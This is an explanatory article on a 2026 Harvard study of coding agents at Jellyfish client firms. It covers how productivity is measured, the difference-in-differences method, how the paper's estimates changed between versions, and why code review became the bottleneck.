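# The 2026 Harvard coding-agent study compared with earlier evidence on AI and developer productivity

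## What is counted between writing code and releasing software

Software companies have given AI tools a growing share of their programming since 2022, and researchers have tried to measure how much more software they produce as a result. In the August version of their Harvard working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) estimated that firms adopting coding agents (AI tools that carry out whole programming tasks) wrote about 30% more lines of code without finishing measurably more work. Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, found in 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that code submissions per developer doubled at one company.

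Some of this disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. A change to a program passes through several stages before a customer sees it, and each stage leaves a different record.

### From request to release

Suppose an online shop wants a new payment button. Somebody first writes an issue, which is a tracked task with a description of the change and the name of the person who will make it. Many firms keep their issues in Jira, which its maker, Atlassian, describes as a bug tracker that grew into the main record of a team's work. If the button is part of a bigger project, such as accepting a new payment provider, the project is an epic and the button is one of its issues. A researcher can count the issues that a team opens, but a manager can raise that count by splitting the button into three issues, for the design, the code and the translated label. Coding agents may also raise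 it, since Atlassian is working on a way for them to log flaws they find while doing other tasks. Logging a flaw, even a real one, doesn't give the shop a new feature.

Once a developer has written the code, the lines added are easy to count but just as easy to inflate. Someone who copies the 200 lines of the old card button adds far more than someone who reuses them with five. In the interviews behind *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one engineer described finding the same thousand lines in two places, next to an unused function. Another participant's organisation had gone from roughly four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected fifteen million a month, and the participant had no way to value them. Some companies publish the share of their code that AI wrote, which is even less reliable. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, there is no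 known standard for tagging AI-written lines, so a rising share can mean either that developers are using AI more or that more code is being counted as AI-written.

Developers save their code as they work in commits, each a labelled set of changes that the team can undo. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, treat the commit as the basic unit of a program's recorded history, and both they and Chen and Stratton count commits. But commits have no fixed size. One developer building a button might commit once, when it works, while another commits after the layout, after the click works and after every correction, making six commits for the same button.

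The next unit counted is the pull request, a bundle of changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main code. A pull request is closer than a commit to a piece of work that the developer considers ready, but one feature can still be split into two pull requests, and developers have more reason to split their work once management sets a target. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineering productivity should double within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Staff could have met that target by submitting smaller pull requests or working longer days, so He and colleagues also tracked the size of pull requests and the number of days each developer was active.

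Another developer usually reviews the pull request, and researchers can count the comments and rounds of revision or measure the wait. Bots accounted for about 38% of the review records at He and colleagues' company, so they started timing at the first human review or comment. They also separated reviews containing a written comment from silent approvals. Each approval is logged as a review, however much of the code the reviewer read.

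Once the change is approved, someone merges the pull request into the main code. A merge shows that the code passed review, and a team that relaxes its reviews will merge more. A merge also doesn't always end the work. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, traced merged pull requests to the later ones that repaired them. If the team merges a faulty payment button on Monday and the repair on Wednesday, the merge count rises by two although the team has added only one button.

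Deployment puts the merged code on the machines that customers use. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, names product decisions, quality checks, compliance and release processes among the things that hold up shipping, and a payment button would probably run into all of them. For this stage *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends measures from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, as a starting point:

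- lead time, or how long a change takes to get through;
- deployment frequency;
- change failure rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in use;
- recovery time after a failure.

Deployment frequency is also an imperfect measure of how much software reaches customers. A team can raise it by splitting the same work into smaller deployments, or can deploy a feature while a setting hides it from every customer.

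Chen and Stratton count an issue as resolved when the work on it goes into production, and a resolved epic is a completed project or feature. These counts are much closer to what the company wanted than lines of code are, but they can be too high or too low. *Queue &amp; AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical team that completes more tickets after adopting AI and then gets more and more bug-fix requests, each of which adds another resolved issue when it is completed. If developers with AI take on bigger issues, however, the count can stay flat even though they are producing more. Chen and Stratton checked for this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue.

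The last record is the release, a numbered version of a program, usually with a list of what changed. Phone apps have releases, but a website may have none because each deployment reaches its visitors directly. Demirer and colleagues count releases on GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together, while Chen and Stratton count resolved issues and epics and do not measure releases. Release counts rise when maintainers publish weekly instead of monthly, and a new version may attract no users. For that reason, Demirer and colleagues also looked at ratings and downloads in app marketplaces.

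### Output, delivery and speed

Lines of code, commits and submitted pull requests measure coding output, which is what developers produce before anyone accepts it. Resolved issues, epics, deployments and releases measure delivery, the work that reaches production or users. A merged pull request falls between the two, since a colleague or a bot has accepted the code but users may not have it yet. Pass-through is the share of the percentage gain in output that also appears in delivery. If a firm's commits rise by 40% and its resolved issues by 10%, pass-through is a quarter.

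Speed on a single task is another measure, and it can rise or fall without output doing the same. Suppose a researcher times a developer building the payment button, and it takes two hours with AI and four without. The developer might spend the saved hours building a second button, which raises output, or reviewing other people's code, which leaves their own commit count unchanged. Conversely, someone who supervises three agents at once may wait longer for each task but finish more in a week. Much of the job also doesn't appear in the code. He et al. note that pull-request counts miss design, meetings and mentoring.

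### Three generations of tools

"AI" also means different things in different studies. GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely adopted coding assistant built on a large language model, in June 2022. It suggested the next stretch of code as the developer typed. ChatGPT appeared that November, and developers began asking it questions and pasting the answers into their files. In September 2023, Copilot and a rival, Cursor, added a chat window inside the code editor.

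Demirer and colleagues date synchronous coding agents to early 2025. A developer writes a sentence or two asking for the payment button, and the agent searches the existing code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The developer watches, approves the changes and stays responsible for the code that is added.

An asynchronous agent works alone until it is done. On 19 May 2025, GitHub introduced one that developers start by assigning it an issue, as they would a colleague. The agent runs on a remote machine, writes and tests the code, and submits a draft pull request. The distinction between the two kinds of agent has since become less clear, because products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either way.

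What a count of commits or pull requests measures depends on the generation of AI tool. A developer using a completion assistant still makes every commit, but an asynchronous agent makes commits and opens pull requests itself. Researchers then have to decide whether to count those as the work of the developer who assigned the task. Researchers who decide differently can report different gains from the same week's work.

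### Randomised trials and difference-in-differences

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, or on which tasks a developer may use it. If a coin toss assigns each of 200 tasks to be done with or without AI, the two groups should match, apart from chance differences, in difficulty, urgency and even factors that nobody recorded. If the AI group then takes less time, the tool is the likely reason.

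A trial that times single tasks cannot show whether a company releases more software. A trial that gives the tool to half a team can also miss delays that affect everyone. If the extra code slows down reviews, both halves wait longer, and comparing them does not reveal the delay. Trials also need people who are willing to work without the tool. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably biased its estimate of the speed-up downwards. Its time records had also become unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

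Most firms did not toss a coin before buying these tools, so many researchers turn to difference-in-differences. Say one firm adopts a coding agent and goes from 100 pull requests a month to 140, while a similar firm without the agent goes from 100 to 115 over the same period. A plain before-and-after comparison would credit the agent with 40. Difference-in-differences takes off the growth that happened anyway:

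(140 − 100) − (115 − 100) = 25

When many firms or developers adopt in different months, the design is "staggered" and researchers fit it as a regression. One version that He and colleagues use looks like this:

log(*y*ᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + β · Adoptedᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer *i* submits in month *t*. The term αᵢ accounts for everything constant about that developer, γₜ accounts for anything that affected all developers in that month, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. Adoptedᵢₜ is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of using AI. β is on a log scale, so a value of 0.20 multiplies output by e^0.20, a rise of about 22%.

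Reading β as the effect of AI requires assuming parallel trends, meaning that without the tool the adopters would have changed in step with the comparison group. He and colleagues give an example. If every developer responds to the company's target by splitting work into 10% more pull requests, the month term absorbs the increase and β is unaffected. But if the keenest developers take up AI and start working evenings in the same month, β includes the effect of the evening work. Researchers can check whether adopters were already pulling ahead before adoption. It is reassuring if they were not, but this check cannot detect a change in habits that began at adoption.

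It helps if routine procedures set the adoption date. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some firms than at others for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast the firms are growing. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of hiring, similarly relies on the timing of each firm's contract review for GitHub Copilot.

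The choice of comparison group can also bias the estimate. Comparing later adopters with early adopters whose gains are still growing makes the estimated effect too small; newer estimators compare adopters only with those who have not yet started. Supposed non-adopters may be using AI on private accounts. Demirer and colleagues get round this by matching each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. The estimate also depends on whether the adopter is a person or a firm. When a firm buys licences and half its engineers ignore them, a firm-level estimate averages over users and non-users, and will usually be smaller than an estimate for the users.

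### What "no significant effect" means

A new sample of firms would give a slightly different estimate even if the true effect were the same. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out. The usual level is 95%, which means that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true effect. The interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance variation between samples.

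If a study estimates a gain of 8% with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 14%. Researchers call this effect statistically significant because the interval excludes zero. With a standard error of 6 points, the interval runs from about −4% to 20%, and the effect is not statistically significant, although the best guess is still 8%. The data are then too noisy to distinguish a gain of 8%, or even 15%, from no gain, so the result doesn't show that the tool has no effect.

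Chen and Stratton's estimates of the effect of coding agents on finished work were small, positive and not statistically significant, and they could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Their data are consistent with a true gain of 5% or 10%, but not with a gain of 30%, which would be in line with the growth in code.

A null result is therefore less informative when its interval is wide. Chen and Stratton also examined employment after firms adopted agents. They ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment and called this a "precise zero". Their "noisier" zero for engineers ruled out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a loss of one engineer in ten remains possible. The data included some 300 million work events, but adoption happened firm by firm, so the number of firms, 718, limits precision far more than the number of events does.

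## The Harvard study: effects on code and finished work

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard, wrote *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm: Bottlenecks in Software Production* as a job-market paper, the research that young economists present when applying for university posts. Earlier studies had found that AI speeds up particular tasks. Chen and Stratton asked whether firms finish more work as a result, because a task that AI speeds up may still have to wait for one that it doesn't.

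The first version of the Harvard study is dated 7 January 2026, and revisions followed on 4 August and 14 November. The sample and the estimates changed between versions. The press covered the study in October, so those news reports use figures from the August version.

### Records from Jellyfish

The data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. Jellyfish connects to systems that its clients already use, and the August version combines five kinds of record:

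- personnel information;
- code histories from services such as GitHub;
- issues and epics from trackers such as Jira;
- meetings from calendars such as Google's;
- use of three AI tools: GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

The combined data cover about 300 million events from some 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. Unlike a study of GitHub alone, this one can compare code and finished work from the same firms. If an online shop's developers write 30% more code after the shop buys a coding agent, Chen and Stratton can check its Jira records to see whether the shop also completed more projects.

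Every firm in the sample is a Jellyfish client. In an earlier post on Jellyfish's site, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton describe the firms as clients that opted into research. A company that pays for engineering analytics has probably thought harder than most about how its teams work. Woodruff (2026) makes the same point in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* and presumes that such companies are more disciplined than average. It's hard to know which way this biases the results. A disciplined firm may be better at turning code into features, but its reviewers may also hold up more of the code. The sample averages nearly 1,000 workers per firm, presumably counting people who have since left, so the results may not apply to a start-up with three programmers and no code review.

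The list of AI tools is also short. A firm whose developers used only OpenAI's Codex would not appear in the usage records and could be placed in the comparison group as a firm without agents. Any firms misclassified this way would make the estimated effect of agents too small for both code and finished work.

The research received funding from the Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship, the Stone Program on inequality at the Harvard Kennedy School, and the AI at Work Program of Schmidt Sciences. Jellyfish supplied the data, and its staff shared their knowledge of AI and software engineering. Under the research agreement, the company could read the manuscript only to check that it disclosed nothing proprietary. Chen and Stratton state that Jellyfish did not review the science.

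Jellyfish has a commercial interest in a finding that coding is no longer the main constraint. In its post about the January version, the company urged managers to map their delivery pipelines and find out where work gets stuck, which is close to the service it sells. However, the agreement gave the company no say over the findings.

### Early and late adopters

The study uses a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose the online shop starts using an agent in March 2025, a bank follows in October and an airline never does. From March to September, the bank and the airline both show how a firm would have developed without an agent, and from October only the airline does. The study repeats this comparison across hundreds of firms and many adoption dates to estimate an average effect.

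In their earlier post, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from the day it began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor, however few of its engineers used it.

The design assumes that early adopters and the other firms would have followed parallel trends without agents. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by arguing that the length of the purchasing process has little to do with a firm's growth. If fast-growing firms do get through purchasing sooner, their growth would inflate the apparent effect of agents, and the true gain in finished work would be even smaller than the estimate. If firms instead buy agents because they are falling behind on their projects, the estimates would be too low.

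In both cases, though, code and finished work would tend to rise or fall together, since a growing firm writes more code and completes more projects. Differences in growth therefore don't easily explain why code rose by 30% while finished work barely rose.

Jellyfish's own benchmark shows how much a study's design can affect its results. Using data from more than 700 companies, Jellyfish found that the quarter with the highest AI adoption had twice the pull-request throughput of low adopters over three months. But this compares different companies, and the high adopters may have been submitting more pull requests all along. Chen and Stratton, who compare changes within firms, found in August that agents raised pull requests by 23%. Part of the difference between the two estimates may still be a real effect of AI, since heavy users ought to gain more than the average adopter.

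### The January version

Jellyfish described the preliminary version as a study of 100,000 software engineers at 500 companies. The study found that developers were coding faster and that code quality did not seem to suffer, but it found no significant increase in features shipped and no visible shift towards higher-value work. Jellyfish's summary does not give the sizes of these effects or separate assistants from agents.

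Nicholas Arcolano, Jellyfish's head of research, offered several explanations in the same post. Writing code may not have been the main source of delay, because teams also wait for requirements, design decisions, reviews and tests. Engineers may spend the time they save on more thorough testing or on old problems in the code. Many companies were using AI for low-risk work such as bug backlogs and not for important features. Arcolano also thought it might be too early to see an effect on delivery, a possibility that became more interesting after the November revision.

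The number of people in the data then rose about sevenfold by August, to 700,000, while the number of firms rose only from 500 to 718. The added firms can hardly account for all of that increase. The two versions probably count people differently, because Jellyfish's figure is for software engineers while the August version refers to workers.

### The August version

The 4 August version gives separate results for coding assistants and coding agents. After firms adopted assistants, their developers added 12% more lines of code, made 9% more commits and submitted 5% more pull requests, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Lines of code are probably a noisier measure than commits, which would widen their confidence interval and explain why the larger increase was not significant.

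Agents had larger effects, all of them significant. Developers added 30% more lines, made 20% more commits and submitted 23% more pull requests. These figures imply that the average pull request got only about 6% longer (1.30 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.06), so most of the extra code came from additional pull requests. Chen and Stratton place these gains at the lower end of recent estimates and attribute this to measuring adoption by firm.

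Chen and Stratton did not count releases, so they used resolved issues and epics as a proxy for delivered work. A resolved issue does not show that customers used or wanted the result. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted either kind of tool, but none of the increases was statistically significant. For agents, Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase of more than 12% of the pre-adoption average.

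That 12% is the top of the confidence interval, so the best estimate must have been much lower. Because the result was not significant, the interval included zero. The best estimate lies at the interval's midpoint, which can be no higher than 6%. The August data therefore point to a gain in finished work of between zero and 6%, at most a fifth of the 30% increase in lines of code. Even a 12% gain would be only two-fifths of that increase.

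The same figures imply that each resolved issue involved more code. If pull requests rose by 23% and resolved issues by no more than 12%, pull requests per resolved issue rose by at least 10%. Some of the extra code may have been repairs, some may never have reached production, and the issues may have become larger.

### Did the issues get bigger?

Suppose a team used to resolve 100 issues a month, each a day's work. With an agent it resolves 105, but its manager, knowing the agent is fast, now puts 20% more work into each issue. The team resolves only 5% more issues but does 26% more work (1.05 × 1.20 = 1.26). If this happened across the sample, most of the gap between code and finished work would come from firms putting more work into each issue.

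To check whether managers wrote bigger issues after adoption, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue. They did not use actual completion times because an agent that halves the time would make a large issue look like a small one. Bigger issues should have raised the average predicted time, but Chen and Stratton found no evidence that it rose.

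In an earlier post, Chen and Stratton described a way to analyse text on this scale, using the descriptions of about 17 million Jira issues. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, label a 1% sample drawn from every company with the type of task (such as a bug or a change to the user interface) and the skills it required. They then trained a neural network to reproduce those labels and applied it to the whole set.

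They used these labels to check whether the mix of work had changed. They classed a task as exposed to AI if it relied on coding and needed little knowledge of the particular company. Before adoption, 54% of an average worker's monthly tasks were exposed, and adoption raised that share by one percentage point. Few engineers moved on to planning and strategy, and if anything, engineers got slightly more coding to do. However, the post covers only interactive use of Copilot and Cursor, and Chen and Stratton warn that agents could have very different effects.

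The predicted-length check is a good answer to the objection that managers wrote bigger issues, but it is less useful for ruling out the possibility that developers did more work on each issue than anyone had asked for. If an issue requests a payment button and the developer has the agent add tests and documentation as well, a prediction based on the issue's description would stay the same despite the extra work. Arcolano raised this possibility in Jellyfish's post, citing earlier company research in which AI-assisted pull requests contained 18% more code. In the August version, lines of code grew only slightly faster than pull requests, so most of the extra code cannot have come from larger pull requests. Developers could still have put the extra tests into separate pull requests.

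### Employment

Flat output would be less disappointing if firms had produced it with fewer people. Some companies have announced layoffs and attributed them to AI, while others have said they are hiring. Chen and Stratton therefore looked at both total employment, measured by the number of people who list the firm as their employer on LinkedIn, and engineering employment, measured by the number of workers active on Jellyfish. They found no significant change in either that they could attribute to AI.

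The "precise zero" for total employment excludes a fall of more than 2.9%, but it doesn't exclude larger percentage cuts among engineers. In a firm where one employee in five is an engineer, cutting a tenth of the engineers lowers total employment by only 2%. LinkedIn profiles may also be out of date, because people who lose a job don't always update them straight away.

Chen and Stratton could exclude only a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. They describe their result on finished work as output at the level of the firm, so output per engineer may have changed by a different amount. If a firm resolved 5% more issues with 10% fewer engineers, each engineer would be resolving about 17% more (1.05 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.17). The August estimates neither exclude nor support that combination. The simplest reading is that firms kept roughly the same number of engineers, who wrote more code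 and finished slightly more work.

### The October headlines

Several technology sites reported the August version within a few days of each other, mostly under headlines that were stronger than the result. In the headline of *AI agents are great at writing new code*, a TechRadar report, Hale (2026) added that "the human bottleneck slows everything down". Reviews did get slower, but finished issues and epics both rose slightly.

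WinFuture's headline, *Programmier-KI produziert zwar mehr Code, aber nicht mehr Software* (2026), translates as "Programming AI produces more code, but not more software". In its opening sentence, WinFuture more accurately wrote that agents do not increase software production as much as code production. But it then claimed that developers ultimately save no time. An unchanged number of Jira issues cannot establish that, because developers might finish a feature sooner and spend the rest of the day on work that Jira doesn't record.

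The Swiss outlet Netzwoche's *Harvard-Studie stellt Produktivitätsversprechen von KI infrage* (2026) presented the study as casting doubt on AI's promise of higher productivity. It cautiously summarized the finding, saying that more code does "not automatically" mean more finished software. Pipeline Mag's AI-generated article *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) blamed the quality of the agents' drafts. It also noted that the study's data ended in March 2026, before the release of the agents in use when the article was published.

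The August data are consistent with a modest gain in finished work. A company would probably welcome resolving 6% more issues a year without hiring anyone.

### The November revision

Woodruff, who writes a newsletter about software design, published an account of the 14 November version on 20 November. The revised data run to August 2026 and contain 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), the page for a German podcast episode about the study, gives the same numbers of engineers and firms. The November effect sizes below come from Woodruff's account.

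| Effect of coding agents | August version (Chen and Stratton) | November version (Woodruff) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Small rise, not significant; above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |

Assistants still had essentially no effect on resolved issues. The new estimate for agents, 13.7%, is above the upper limit Chen and Stratton had set three months earlier and more than double the highest possible value of the August estimate.

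The two versions are closer than they look. A "borderline" result is usually near the 5% or 10% significance level. At either level, an estimate of 13.7% would have a standard error of about seven or eight percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to between 27% and 30%. A true effect of 8% or 10% would fit both versions. But the versions share most of their data, so chance should move the estimate less than it would between two separate samples.

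In November, as in August, finished work grew much less than code. It rose 13.7%, while lines of code rose 44%, a pass-through of about 31%. Even the top of the rough interval for finished work is well below 44%.

Some of the additional resolved issues may have been repairs to faulty AI-written code. But according to Woodruff, bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, and the estimate was a very slight fall. That makes it less likely that repairs account for the increase. Woodruff adds that bug reports in Jira are very different from a count of failures in production, and that the paper has no data on such failures.

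The estimate may have risen because firms in the new data had used agents for longer. A firm that adopted an agent in January 2026 had at most three months of use in the August version and up to eight in the November version. A large feature can take more than three months to build, and a team may need time to reorganise around a new tool. This would fit Arcolano's suggestion in the Jellyfish post that it was too early to see an effect on delivery.

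Firms could also switch to newer models between April and August 2026, and a better agent might produce code that needs less correction before it goes into production. If so, the August estimate could have been right for the agents in use at the time.

The sample also has 63 fewer firms, and Woodruff gives no reason for the drop. If agents had done little for the firms that left, removing them would raise the average even if nothing had changed at the remaining firms. Chen and Stratton may also have changed how they process the data or determine adoption dates, as researchers often do between drafts.

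The coding estimates may have grown because engineers take up an agent gradually after their firm buys it, because newer agents write more code, or because the 655 firms include a larger share of heavy users. The growth is consistent with all three explanations. Chen and Stratton could isolate the effect of the sample by using only the firms that appear in both versions and cutting the data off at March 2026. Separating the effect of longer use from that of better agents is harder, because firms have the most practice in the same months that they have the newest models. Comparing firms that adopted agents at different dates but had used them for the same length of time would help.

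Not all commentary reflected the revision. *KI avslører flaskehalsene i utviklingsarbeidet* (Rinnan, 2026), an opinion piece published on the Norwegian site Digi on 25 November, still cited the Harvard study as showing more AI-generated code but no more finished solutions. That was close to the August result, but the revised best estimate was that firms with agents resolved nearly 14% more issues, though the margin of error was wide enough that the true figure could be close to zero or twice as high.

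## What happened to the extra code in review

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code written and work finished to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more pull requests needed revision. Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that reviewers had previously kept up by luck, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it. Agents write code much faster than junior engineers do, and senior engineers' reading speed has not increased.

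### Longer waits and more corrections

The August figures in this table come from Pipeline Mag's account of the paper and the November figures from Woodruff's.

| After firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Wait for a reviewer | – | +59.9% |
| Active review time | – | +58.5% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
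| Share sent back for changes | from 13% to about 25% | – |
| Size of pull requests | No significant change | – |
| Staff | Share who review: +14% | Review labour: +43.4%; coding labour: −22.7% |

The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back nearly doubled. Suppose the online shop's developers submitted 100 pull requests a month before they had an agent, and reviewers returned 13. With the agent they submit 123, and reviewers return about 31. The number that pass without a request for changes rises only 6%, from 87 to 92. The highest value that the August best estimate for finished work could take is also 6%. The match may be a coincidence, because developers can correct a returned pull request and merge it later.

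In the November figures, the total time to approval rose by less than either the wait or the active review. If those two made up all of that time, the total would have risen by between 58.5% and 59.9%. The three estimates probably cover slightly different sets of pull requests. The differences between them are small, and all three show increases of more than 50%.

A longer review delay doesn't by itself reduce how much work a firm finishes each month. If approval takes three days instead of two, then after a one-time lag of a day, the team approves as many pull requests a week as before. Slow reviews reduce finished work only if pull requests pile up, if developers abandon some of them, or if reviewing and correcting them takes time away from new work.

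### From coding to reviewing

There is good evidence that developers spent more of their time on review. In Woodruff's account of the November version, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If the total hours spent on the two stayed the same, review's share of that time rose from about a third to about half.

These figures also imply that agents sped up coding itself by more than the headline numbers indicate. Firms produced 44% more lines with 22.7% less coding labour, or about 86% more lines per hour of coding (1.44 ÷ 0.773 ≈ 1.86). Developers spent part of the time saved reviewing each other's code.

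Firms also asked more people to review. In the August version, the share of workers who review rose by 14%, but pull requests rose by 23%. With a roughly constant workforce, each reviewer therefore had about 8% more pull requests to handle (1.23 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 1.08).

Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and concludes that a firm's review capacity depends on how many staff understand each part of the system. A new engineer at the online shop could read the payment code on the first day but might not know which other parts of the site depend on it. Woodruff also writes that random assignment would have produced 17.2%, but that may be the share of reviews by people who did not know the code, since the two percentages add up to exactly 100.

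Firms may choose reviewers who know the code partly out of habit, so the 82.8% doesn't prove that nobody else could review it. But if agents write more of the code, fewer engineers will get to know it by writing it, and there could be fewer such reviewers.

### More code, worse drafts or stricter rules?

The growing number of pull requests explains the longer wait for a reviewer. It doesn't easily explain why reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests, since people with more to read in the same week are more likely to skim. In an essay on 18 November, Woodruff claimed that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it without reviewing it properly. Woodruff withdrew the claim two days later, after reading the revised Harvard paper.

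The higher volume of pull requests may also account for some of the increase in active review time. If active review time counted only hours of work, 35.7% more pull requests with 58.5% more time on each would require 115% more review labour (1.357 × 1.585 ≈ 2.15), but review labour rose by only 43.4%. Active review time therefore probably includes pauses in which the reviewer does other work or waits for the author to reply, and these pauses are longer when people are busier.

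Pipeline Mag argues that since pull requests did not get bigger, reviewers must be asking for more corrections because each draft has more problems. Chen and Stratton's model allows for this, because in it AI changes both how much code developers produce and how good it is. If poor quality causes the delay, adding reviewers would not address the cause, and lasting improvement would have to come from better agents.

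The share of pull requests returned nearly doubled, which is the best evidence that drafts got worse. The 35% rise in comments per pull request is weaker evidence, because AI review tools wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the Harvard count includes those comments, and if AI tools wrote few before the firms adopted agents, comments by people rose by only about 4% per pull request (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04).

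Drafts may be worse because developers check them less, not because the agent writes worse code. A developer who used to test a payment button thoroughly before submitting it may now leave the reviewer to find the mistakes. Reviewers may also ask for more changes because corrections now take less time. A reviewer who once let a clumsy function name pass to spare a colleague half an hour may now object to it because an agent can change it in a minute.

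A third explanation is that firms tightened their rules. Pipeline Mag describes one of the study's interviews (Woodruff counts 21), in which a junior engineer said the firm began requiring senior approval for any AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. The engineer's colleagues could make commits very quickly, "but code review was still the bottleneck". Only one senior engineer had permission to approve changes on the project, and that person could look at the junior engineer's work about once a week.

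Under a rule like that, a pull request can wait longer and draw more objections even if the code is as good as before. But this firm introduced the rule because faulty AI-written code had reached production. Stricter approval there was partly a response to poor quality, so it would be hard to say how much of the extra delay came from the rule and how much from the quality of the code.

Bug reports did not change significantly in the November data, which could mean that drafts got worse and reviewers caught the additional faults, or equally that drafts were no worse and reviewers had become stricter. A better test would compare agent-written and human-written pull requests at the same firm. If reviewers returned more of both, the likelier cause would be stricter standards in general. If they returned more of the agents' work only, the cause would be either worse drafts or rules aimed at AI,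 and the dates on which firms changed their approval rules could help separate those two.

On the current evidence, the extra volume of code probably explains much of the wait for review. Worse drafts probably explain more of the returned pull requests than new rules do, because only one of the 21 interviews supports the new-rules explanation, and such rules would have to be common to double the average across hundreds of firms.

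A survey suggests that few organisations consistently apply clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe about code review, as Kerner (2026) reports in the VentureBeat article *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. Only 14% said that their organisation had clearly defined standards for such code and applied them consistently. Another 42% said that it applied its guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said that it left the decision to each team.

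CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and stands to gain if companies believe they are short of reviewers. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. While 38% said that review cycles had slowed since their organisation adopted AI, 25% said that they had sped up.

Some of the answers appear to conflict with the Harvard records. Two-thirds of respondents said that pull requests had grown, while the August version found no significant change in size. Respondents may remember one enormous pull request better than the 20 small ones before it. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of the system. That is compatible with the 82.8% familiarity figure, because a reviewer can know the payment code well and still not foresee how changing it will affect refunds.

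### Reviews in open-source projects

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found the opposite change: reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after developers adopted agents. The study, which appeared at the software-engineering conference ESEM 2026, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after adoption.

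Awan attributes the decline in review thoroughness to wider trends in software development rather than to agents, because reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories without any agent activity. The only large change that seemed to come from agents was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Testing improved slightly on all three of the study's measures, and developers put as much effort into coding as before.

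Chen and Stratton also have a comparison group, so a trend that affects everyone should not produce their result. Such a trend would still change what the result means in hours, because reviews at adopting firms could have slowed fairly modestly while reviews elsewhere got faster. For example, if reviews at both groups of firms initially took ten hours, and those at firms without agents then fell to eight, a 49% increase relative to those firms would put adopters at about 12 hours, not 15.

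The two studies' results may also differ because they cover different workplaces. A company can require a particular person's approval and pay that person to read carefully, while an open-source maintainer is often a volunteer who can merge a change after a glance. Developers in the comparison repositories may have used agents on their own machines without leaving a visible trace. If many did, Awan's comparison would understate the effect of agents on reviews.

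### Why AI reviewers did not remove the delay

Nearly 80% of the Harvard firms had used AI review tools by March 2026. But according to Pipeline Mag, these tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, so people still did the great majority of reviews without them. On the pull requests where the tools did appear, they left about twice as many comments as the average pull request received from people and AI combined (23.3 ÷ 10.8 ≈ 2.2).

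Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents* describes similarly uneven use. Among companies with AI reviewers, the average company used them on 22% of its reviews, and only a handful used them on more than half. Jellyfish used language models to track what happened after each AI review through the comments and commits. People responded to 56% of the AI reviews, and just 18% seemed to lead to a change in the code.

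To help the junior engineer whose pull requests waited a week for one person's approval, the firm would have had to let an AI reviewer or more people approve code. A better AI reviewer without that power would not have helped. Most organisations seem reluctant to let AI tools approve code. In Kerner's report, 74% of respondents said that a human always or usually checks what an AI reviewer flags. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes go out without human review. Engineers there who release risky changes without asking for a review can't release code unreviewed again until their record improves.

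Jellyfish tried an AI reviewer on its own staff and reported much better results. It switched on Bugbot, a tool from Cursor, for 18 engineers on 6 June 2025 and compared the next 43 working days with the previous 43. Pull requests per engineer rose from 11.4 to 23.9, the share on which reviewers requested changes fell from 4.9% to 3.0%, and bugs per engineer fell from 2.7 to 2.2.

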